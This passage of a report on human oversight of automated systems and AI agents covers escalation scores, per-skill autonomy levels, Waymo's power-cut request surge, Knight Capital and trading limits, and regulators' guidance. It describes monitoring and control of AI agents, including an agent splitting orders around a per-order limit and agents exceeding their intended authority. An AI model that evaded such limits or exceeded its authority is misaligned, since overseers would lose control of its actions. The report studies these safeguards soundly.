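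On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, one small agent working alone succeeded 37% of the time. With LEASH, which passed 64% of tasks to the stronger model, the success rate was 74%. Passing on the same share of tasks at random gave 62%. Claude Opus 5 working on every task scored 73% and cost $0.51 per task, compared with $0.41 for LEASH. Across four small agents, LEASH beat passing tasks on at random by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points.

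After a handover, the small agent watches the stronger one and computes its score every third step. If the score is high, LEASH discards the next action and makes the stronger agent think again. Of the 31 tasks where this happened, about 20 succeeded, compared with 15 when the feature was off. That difference is too small to be conclusive.

The score is only moderately accurate. At the start of a task, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 across the four small agents. During the work, it was 0.61 and 0.58 for the two agents with reported results. In Azevedo's example, reviewers with a reliable signal might see 85% of errors by checking half the work. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.61 would put only about 59% of errors in that half. The output would then be 72% correct, compared with 70% from checking a random half and a target of 80%.

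LEASH also escalates to another model rather than to a person. Handing over 64% of tasks may make sense when the stronger model costs cents, but handing that many to a professional would leave them doing most of the work. Escalation helps only when the recipient can do better. Anthropic's human testers, for example, caught few of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed. Wang and colleagues admit that their score estimates the small agent's risk of failure, not the benefit of a handover, and that the two may differ when a task is hard for both models.

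Recent incidents are facts rather than estimates, but a supervisor who waits for one before stepping in is always too late to prevent the first error. In the AgentLogs test, 29 of the 52 incidents were the first in their session, as were 159 of the 270 failures in ODCV-Bench. Even with immediate detection, such a supervisor could not have prevented more than half of them.

A check for unfamiliar input can catch some of these first errors. If an invoice arrives in a layout the agent has never processed, the clerk can look at it before anything goes wrong. But a new layout may be easy to process, and an invoice in a familiar layout may still contain mistakes, so this check works best alongside other signals. LEASH's score can't replace it because the score compares an input's distance from past successes with its distance from past failures, and an input equally far from both scores zero, however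 unfamiliar it is.

### Authority one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes using such signals both to hand over single cases and to change an agent's authority over a type of work. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill, so it might send appointment reminders on its own while a person still approves everything it writes to a client.

| Level | The agent | The person |
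|---|---|---|
| Observe | Studies how people work | Guides its observations |
| Sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepares work for use | Approves it before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Handles exceptions |

A person can move the agent from observing to the sandbox after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, the share of outputs that needed a human correction. The rate in the latest batch must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the firm has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent automatically, without authorisation, if corrections become too frequent or inputs too unfamiliar, and the agent must then earn promotion again.

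Making authority easier to lose than to gain is sensible when a bad action does more harm than an unnecessary review. But under the requirement for improvement, an agent that is excellent from the start would never qualify, because if it needed no corrections three batches ago, its correction rate can't be lower now. A firm could avoid this by requiring only that the rate stay low.

Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean a careless reviewer rather than a skilled agent, and recommend periodic tests with planted errors. The problem is worse at the autonomous level, where people review only exceptions, so few errors would appear as corrections even if the agent's performance declined. Automatic demotion would then depend mostly on the quality score and the check for unfamiliar inputs, unless someone also reviewed a random sample.

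Pheo, the company where both authors work, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. A language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the agent received material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.93 when the topic changed and recovered when the system switched to another way of generating answers. The pilot did not test whether the rules for promotion and demotion give agents the right amount of authority.

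Granting authority separately for each skill also requires more evidence. If the invoice firm divided its agent's work into ten skills, it would need 598 error-free cases for each, or almost 6,000 in total, and rare skills might take years to reach 598. Grouping similar skills would be faster, but a good average could then hide a skill that the agent performs badly, as could happen with the drugs on Utah's list.

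## Driverless taxis in a power cut: when many vehicles ask for help at once

An escalation helps only if someone is free to deal with it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, requested confirmation from remote staff that they could cross. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some vehicles waited in the road, in the way of other traffic and at least one fire engine.

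### What the remote staff do

The software that drives a Waymo vehicle can send a question to a person when something on the road is ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where cones are placed in an unusual pattern and the software asks which lane is closed. The person sees live video from the vehicle's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind both. They can mark a lane as closed, ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software checks the proposal against what is happening around the vehicle and can reject it.

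These requests are escalations to remote staff, who can't steer or brake the vehicle and don't watch it between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its staff answer requests in seconds on average and that its vehicles resolve most requests before anyone responds. About half of its remote staff work in the Philippines and half in the United States, where a senior team handles collisions and other emergencies. That team can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep from a fast lane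 onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though nobody had yet done so outside training. Each person is allowed to answer only the types of request they have trained for, so fewer than 70 may be available for any one request.

### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo (2026) later described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text messages to the company's chief executive. The timeline below combines these three sources.

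| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and vehicles cross without notable trouble |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own sites have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that the service is still running |
| 5 pm | Requests rise well above the usual level and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a vehicle is blocking a fire engine |
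| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. It sometimes also asks a person to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new. They had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. But a vehicle that asked for confirmation waited until it got an answer, and that evening some vehicles waited at the junction or in the middle of it.

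Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had causes other than the power cut, such as ordinary congestion. The county transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of vehicles.

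Waymo stresses that over 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, but that percentage doesn't measure how long the stops lasted. People had to retrieve about 63 vehicles. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline had its own queue, so the people who knew which vehicles were blocking an emergency could not get through either.

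The vehicles also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, an average of about 19 a minute over the six hours from noon. If every crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation, ten people could have kept up at that rate. So either the requests came in a much denser burst, as Waymo says, or each took far longer than usual, or few of the staff on duty could answer that type of request. Waymo does not explain in its filing why its vehicles coped for five hours and then did not.

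### How one cause overwhelms the staff

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle asks one question every 50 minutes, so an average of 20 requests arrive each minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, one person can answer two a minute, and ten people would be fully occupied. But requests arrive at random moments, and those ten people would have no spare time to catch up after a cluster. A.K. Erlang's formula, devised for telephone exchanges, shows how much a few extra staff help.

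| Staff on duty | Share of requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 68% | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 10% | Under 1 second |

Fifteen staff therefore seem ample, as long as the vehicles become uncertain for unrelated reasons, such as odd cones on one street and a badly parked lorry across town. If independent requests average 20 a minute, 40 or more would arrive in the same minute only about once in two weeks, and 200 practically never would.

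In a power cut, the vehicles all become uncertain for the same reason. Suppose requests rise tenfold, so that each moving vehicle requests help every five minutes. At first, 200 requests arrive each minute and fifteen staff together clear 30. The backlog grows by 170 in the first minute, then more slowly, because waiting vehicles don't send new requests.

| Minutes since the surge began | Vehicles standing still | Wait for a vehicle that asks now |
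|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 537 | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 735 | 24 minutes |
| 30 | 848 | 28 minutes |

The fleet settles with about 850 vehicles waiting and 150 moving. The vehicles still drive as well as before, and each request, taken alone, is a sensible precaution. If the rate of new requests then returned to normal but every waiting vehicle still needed an answer, clearing the backlog would take another 50 minutes.

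Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do when the system treats each vehicle's question separately.

### Five remedies and what they cost

Reserve staff are the most direct remedy. To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the hypothetical fleet would need about 105 people instead of fifteen. At $30 an hour, keeping the extra 90 on duty around the clock would cost almost $24 million a year, and on most days they would have nothing to do. Staff who normally do other work could fill in, but they would need regular practice at answering vehicles' questions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's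 *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had improved its ability to add staff in a major incident, but it gave no numbers.

Ranking requests by urgency costs less. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests arriving each minute come from vehicles blocking a junction. Fifteen staff can answer those within seconds, but then have time for only ten of the other 180. Waymo has added such a triage system, but it can rank requests only by what it can detect, and a stopped vehicle may have no sign that an ambulance three streets away needs to get past. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices into its software, which would supply some of that information. At the hearing, the company's representative would not commit to doing so.

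A person can also make one decision for the whole fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every vehicle there the context it would otherwise have asked for. Staff get an internal alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Speed matters because, in the invented fleet, 280 vehicles would already be standing still after two minutes. Waymo took almost an hour after the surge began to suspend its service.

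When staff make one decision for many vehicles, a mistake reaches all of them. If staff answer 1,000 questions separately and get 1% wrong, about ten vehicles get a wrong answer. If they make one decision for 1,000 vehicles with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that none gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten either way, but a thousand simultaneous mistakes could do far more harm than ten scattered ones. Remote staff do sometimes give wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A shared decision justifies more care, since several experts can spend ten minutes on one question that covers the whole city. Telling vehicles that the power is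 out is also safer than telling them to go, because each one still checks for crossing traffic.

A safe default is an action that the vehicle takes if no answer comes in time. Standing still at a busy junction isn't safe for everyone else, even if it seems safe for the vehicle. Pulling over, as Aurora's trucks are supposed to do, is better if the vehicle can find a space without help, but hundreds of vehicles looking for kerb space at once may not all find it. Waiting also drains the battery. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road for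 hours.

The whole fleet can take the same default action at once, much as a stock exchange halts trading. In November 2026 several Waymo vehicles stalled when streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), and the company suspended its service across much of the Bay Area. The following week, St. Clair (2026) reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the company had agreed to stop before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, put the start at 4 am, with no end date. Vehicles parked in a depot don't block anyone and send no requests for help, but people lose a form of transport in bad weather, and lose it unnecessarily if the storm turns out to be mild.

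The last remedy is for vehicles to ask for help less often. Waymo is refining its confirmation rules so that vehicles cross dark junctions more decisively. The inequality for when review is worthwhile supports this, because the delay, D, rises from a few seconds on a normal day to half an hour in a surge. But the chance of error, p, may also rise when crowded junctions have no lights. Waymo says that the 7,000 crossings went without incident, but the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 2,300 at 95% confidence. Staff had also confirmed an unknown number of those crossings, which may have masked the vehicles' errors and made them look safer than they are.

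### Deferring less when the queue is long

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a mathematical rule for asking for help less often as the queue grows. The rule is for social media, where a program decides whether to keep or remove each post and whether to send it to a person as well. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

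Platforms commonly use fixed thresholds. The program removes posts that it scores as clearly harmful, keeps those that it scores as clearly harmless and sends the rest to reviewers. When many borderline posts arrive together, the queue becomes too long, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle although they could be correcting less obvious errors. Lykouris and Weng's program, called BACID, instead sends a post to review when

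w × r × ℓ > number of similar posts already waiting.

Here r is the expected loss per day if the program relies on its own best guess, ℓ is the number of days people will see the post, and w is the weight given to errors relative to delay. Suppose a post has a 30% chance of doing four units of harm a day and a 70% chance of being worth one unit a day to its readers. Keeping it has an expected loss of 1.2 a day and removing it 0.7, so the program would remove it, and r is 0.7. If people would see the post for ten days and w is 1, the left side is 7. The program asks for a review if six similar posts are waiting but decides on its own if eight are.

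Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by its regret, which is how much more it loses on average than a benchmark policy with the same review capacity. In the worst case, leaving everything to the program or everything to people has a regret that grows at least in proportion to ℓ. BACID's regret grows no faster than the square root of ℓ, even if arrivals and staffing vary over time, so the limit on it only doubles if posts stay visible four times as long. In simulations, BACID also did much better than rules that ignore the queue.

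The program also learns from the reviewers' answers, so if it stops sending them one type of post because the queue is long, it can't check whether its predictions about that type are right. A second version therefore keeps one place in the queue for a post whose review it would learn the most from.

In the power cut, the rule would have sent the first questions about dark signals to staff and then, as similar ones piled up, let the remaining vehicles cross as at any four-way stop. That would probably have kept more of them moving. But the rule needs a provisional decision to apply until a reviewer responds. A post can stay up or come down in the meantime, whereas a Waymo vehicle waiting at a junction stayed where it was. The rule also assumes that reviewers always find the right answer and that r is still correct in an emergency. If dark, crowded junctions are several times more dangerous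 than the program has learned from small power cuts, it will stop sending questions to staff too soon.

### What regulators have asked for

Outsiders can't tell which of these remedies would have been enough, because the necessary figures are secret. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles ask for help. At the city's hearing, Waymo wouldn't say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has per vehicle in operation, or when it would have more capacity. It had already published overall totals for staff and vehicles, but these don't show how many people could answer questions about dark signals at 5 pm on 20 December.

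The utilities commission questioned Waymo in January 2026 as part of a wider review of its rules. Waymo replied that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that those rules needed to address. It also opposed any fixed standard for how quickly support staff must respond to passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as the software improves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also issues permits, was drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be.

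Since 1 July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required operators to let emergency services reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. This addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but the person who answers still needs a way to move the vehicle. The Fourth of July gridlock came three days after the requirement took effect, and the mayor asked the state for standards on driverless vehicles in major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that state regulators barred Waymo's fleet from California freeways in November after a series of safety incidents.

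Cyprus Mail also quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so vehicles might need help more often and be unable to request it. A company could rehearse part of this by simulating a burst of requests and measuring how long its staff take to respond.

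### Surges in professional offices

In an office, too, one change can make an agent uncertain about many cases at once. If a software company changes the layout of its invoices, or a manufacturer recalls a drug, an agent may suddenly escalate hundreds of cases. Suppose the invoice agent escalates 1,000 invoices in a new layout and the clerk needs five minutes for each. The clerk then has 83 hours of work, or about two weeks. If the suppliers have given the firm 30 days to pay, the wait may do no harm, and holding the payments is a safe default. As with making one decision for a whole fleet of taxis, the clerk can also deal with the invoices as a group, by studying a few, correcting how the agent reads the new layout and releasing the rest together.

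Waiting does harm when a patient is about to run out of a blood thinner or a court deadline is approaching. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave a service unusable. In such cases the safe default has to be an action, such as giving a short emergency supply of the medicine or returning to the last working version of the software. Someone has to choose that action in advance and consider what happens if it is used in every case at once. For example, if 600 patients get a three-day supply on Monday, all 600 need a decision by Thursday.

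Professional offices may also find it harder to bring in reserves. An accounts department can borrow a clerk, but a clinic may not be able to find another licensed physician in an afternoon. Its existing physicians could clear the queue by reading less of each case. If the invoice clerk spends 30 seconds on each invoice instead of five minutes, the 1,000 invoices take about eight hours and the backlog clears within a day or so, but most of the checking doesn't get done. Anyone could see the vehicles stopped in the road in San Francisco, but to notice the same failure in an office, a supervisor would have to track how long reviewers spend on each case as well as how many cases are waiting.

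## Electronic trading: fixed limits and automatic halts

Securities trading has a longer record than any other profession of software acting faster than its supervisors. Most of these systems were ordinary programs that followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent interprets a goal and chooses its own methods. Their failures are therefore a poor guide to how an AI agent will behave, but they are very useful for learning how to supervise software that can't wait for a person to approve its actions.

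Brokers and exchanges settled on hard limits. They measure something simple, such as the size of an order or the fall in a price, and stop trading when it passes a level fixed in advance.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, SMARS received 212 small orders and, while processing them, bought and sold more than 397 million shares over 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

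The fault was years old. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but not the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, that server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete.

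Knight could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that normally held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders once it was exceeded. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

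The technology team then made the problem worse. It suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The team had taken over from an automated system without a procedure for such an incident and without clearly understanding what the system was doing, much as Bainbridge described in chemical plants.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. The following table spreads the trades evenly over the 45 minutes and assumes that the loss was always the same percentage of the position.

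| Orders stop after | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been even smaller, since a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. Still, a person who responded very well, noticing the problem, understanding it and disconnecting the system within five minutes, would have lost tens of millions of dollars. At this pace, the account passed its $2 million limit in under a second. An automatic block at that limit would have cut the loss to roughly $140,000.

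The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders, and no procedure for shutting SMARS down when it behaved abnormally. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build such controls. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

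Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year and required most of the missing controls. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

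### The layers of control

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must have controls that are reasonably designed to reject orders above a set price or size, orders that appear to be duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. Each broker sets these limits itself. Other limits apply to a trading firm's losses, the price of each share and the market as a whole.

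| Layer | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Order check | Price or size outside set bounds, or apparent duplicates | The broker rejects the order |
| Credit or capital limit | Total exposure would pass a set amount | The broker rejects further orders |
| Loss limit | A strategy has lost a set amount | The firm's software stops the strategy |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or a preset limit | All open orders are cancelled and new ones blocked |
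| Price band | The best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | All US share trading stops |

A capital limit has to count open orders as well as completed trades. Knight's position limits left out open orders. If a firm with a $50 million limit holds $45 million of shares and has open orders to buy another $10 million, a check on its holdings alone would show it $5 million under the limit, even though filling the orders would put it $5 million over.

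A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders in one step. European Union rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018, and American exchanges offer them too. The switch cannot undo completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still have to sell what it had bought. Staff also have to know when to use it. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

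Price bands follow each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share that has averaged $50, the band is 5% either way, so nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If sellers are offering it at $47.50 and those offers are still open 15 seconds later, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

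A market-wide fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 pm, and each level can stop trading only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day.

The outer layers cannot replace the inner ones. Price bands protect investors from sudden jumps, but a faulty program can ruin its owner while prices move gradually. For example, a share that falls 1% every five minutes loses almost 9% in 45 minutes without reaching a 5% band.

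### Why the limits allow full speed

A computer checks an order in a tiny fraction of a second, so the cost of the review, R, and the cost of the delay, D, are both close to zero in the inequality for when review is worthwhile. The check is therefore worth making on every order, however reliable the program. A person spending ten seconds on each of Knight's four million trades would have needed about 11,000 hours to check them all.

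False alarms are then the main cost. Suppose one order in a million is faulty, a faulty order loses $1 million on average, and the check catches 90% of faulty orders. The check saves $0.90 per order. If it also blocks one good order in 10,000, and each blocked order costs $500 in staff time and missed trades, false alarms cost $0.05 per order. If it blocks one good order in 500, they cost $1.00 per order, which is more than the check saves. Firms therefore set limits well outside normal trading, so that they rarely block good orders on a calm day. They may block more on a busy day, and a firm that raises a limit to avoid this also raises the amount it can lose.

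A capital limit caps L, the loss if something goes wrong. If a firm caps a program's position at $20 million and expects to lose at most 7% in selling it, an error should cost no more than $1.4 million, whatever caused it. The limits don't require an estimate of p, the program's error rate, and unlike the uncertainty signals in the mathematical models, they don't depend on how certain the program is. SMARS had no measure of its own certainty, and if it had, the measure would probably have shown nothing unusual while Power Peg was running.

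A fixed limit works only if the program can't change it. For the same reason, separate databases protect better than instructions to a coding agent. Brokers that give customers market access must generally keep control of the checks. The National Law Review reports SEC staff guidance that a broker may hand specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to run them, and is not trading for its own account.

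An AI agent could work around some of these limits, which SMARS could not do. If a broker rejects orders above $1 million, an agent trying to buy $10 million of shares might split the purchase into eleven smaller orders without intending to evade a control. The limit on single orders would let all eleven through, but limits on total exposure, or on orders over a short period, would still constrain the agent.

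### Whether halts help

Economists argue about market-wide halts and price bands more than about order checks, because a halt also keeps people who have done nothing wrong from trading, and can prevent investors from selling when they most need cash.

The best-known evidence for automatic halts comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. According to the US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds when it detected that further trades could set off a cascade of automatic selling. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, and some traded for a penny. The contrast suggests that the halt helped, but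 it comes from a single afternoon and two different kinds of market.

Older evidence points the other way. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts in single shares with periods when similar price moves had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison cases and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The exchange's staff chose when to call those halts, often because of news, so traders may have had more to react to in the halted shares, but the study still gives reason to doubt that a pause by itself calms trading.

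Another objection is that the prospect of a halt can cause the fall the halt is meant to stop. Suppose trading will halt when the market has fallen 7%, and it is already down 6.5%. An investor who must raise cash that day has a reason to sell at once, in case a halt locks her in, and her sale pushes the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994) derived it from a theoretical model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Using a later model, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a market-wide halt lowers prices and raises volatility even before it is triggered, which makes it more likely to be triggered.

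China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of the rules, and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first limit to the second about a minute after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

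Defenders of halts reply that China's limits were badly placed. Only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart, and the second only triggers another pause. Market falls triggered the 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and that it had found no significant magnet effect. However, the group included the exchanges that operate the halts, and four days in one crisis are a small sample.

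Halts that are sensible individually can also work badly when hundreds happen together, as with the taxis in San Francisco. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC staff study. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds could not do so while some of those shares were paused, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

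On balance, the evidence supports brief halts triggered at levels that markets rarely reach and that are set far enough apart. The evidence on whether halts reduce volatility afterwards is weak. The magnet effect is a much smaller concern for a broker's order checks, because other investors can't see a private limit approaching and remain free to trade when it takes effect.

### What financial regulators have said about AI agents

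According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report, released on 9 December 2025. That report's *GenAI* section warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict its actions.

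These are suggestions, but the existing rules are binding. FINRA regards its rules as neutral between technologies, so if an AI agent sends share orders through a broker, Rule 15c3-5 applies to them as it did to SMARS. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by senior FINRA official Ruppert that InvestmentNews dates to January 2026, lists agents that analyse markets, form strategies and carry out trades among the types that FINRA's members are beginning to explore. Ruppert adds that the list creates no new requirements. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders expect little competition from agents soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

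The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published final guidance on 15 October 2026. It asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A trigger such as "ask before any payment above $10,000" resembles a trading limit because software outside the agent can enforce it. Enforcing "ask when the case is unusual" requires something to judge first which cases are unusual. A trading limit also rejects an order automatically, whereas a request for approval has to wait for a person.

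The Financial Stability Board (FSB) dropped an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the board's warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year, which may not be often enough if an agent gains access to a payment system between reviews.

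In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. The FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and to control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms and their senior managers stay responsible even if another company supplies the agent. This resembles the American requirement that a broker's chief executive certify the firm's controls every year. But a signature alone is weak evidence of compliance. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that it did not certify that the firm complied.

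The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Reporting an event like Knight's $7.5 million loss might have alerted others before a larger one. The same article summarises a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people make and carry out, so banks still have little experience of agents acting alone.

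Regulators have applied the older requirements for restricted authority, records and a responsible manager to AI agents. Outside share trading, they have mostly let firms choose the limits and where to enforce them. A market-wide halt is harder to adapt. If agents at twenty banks used the same model and all misread the same new form, there would be no 7% fall in a shared index to reveal the error and trigger a halt.

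### Actions without a measurable signal

A limit can stop an action only if something measurable is abnormal before much harm is done. In trading, order size, position and price are immediately available as numbers. But an order of normal size for the wrong company's shares still passes every check. The invoice agent's misread payment likewise stays below the bank's $25,000 limit.

| Action | What software can measure at once | What it would miss |
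|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Amount, daily total, new bank details | A wrong amount below the limit |
| Changing live software | Failed requests, number of deleted records | A security hole that nobody has used yet |
| Renewing a prescription | Drug, dose, number of renewals | A drug the patient should stop taking |
| Refusing an insurance claim | Share of claims refused | A wrong refusal in an ordinary-looking case |
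| Filing a court document | Length, deadline, whether cited cases exist | A real case that doesn't support the argument |

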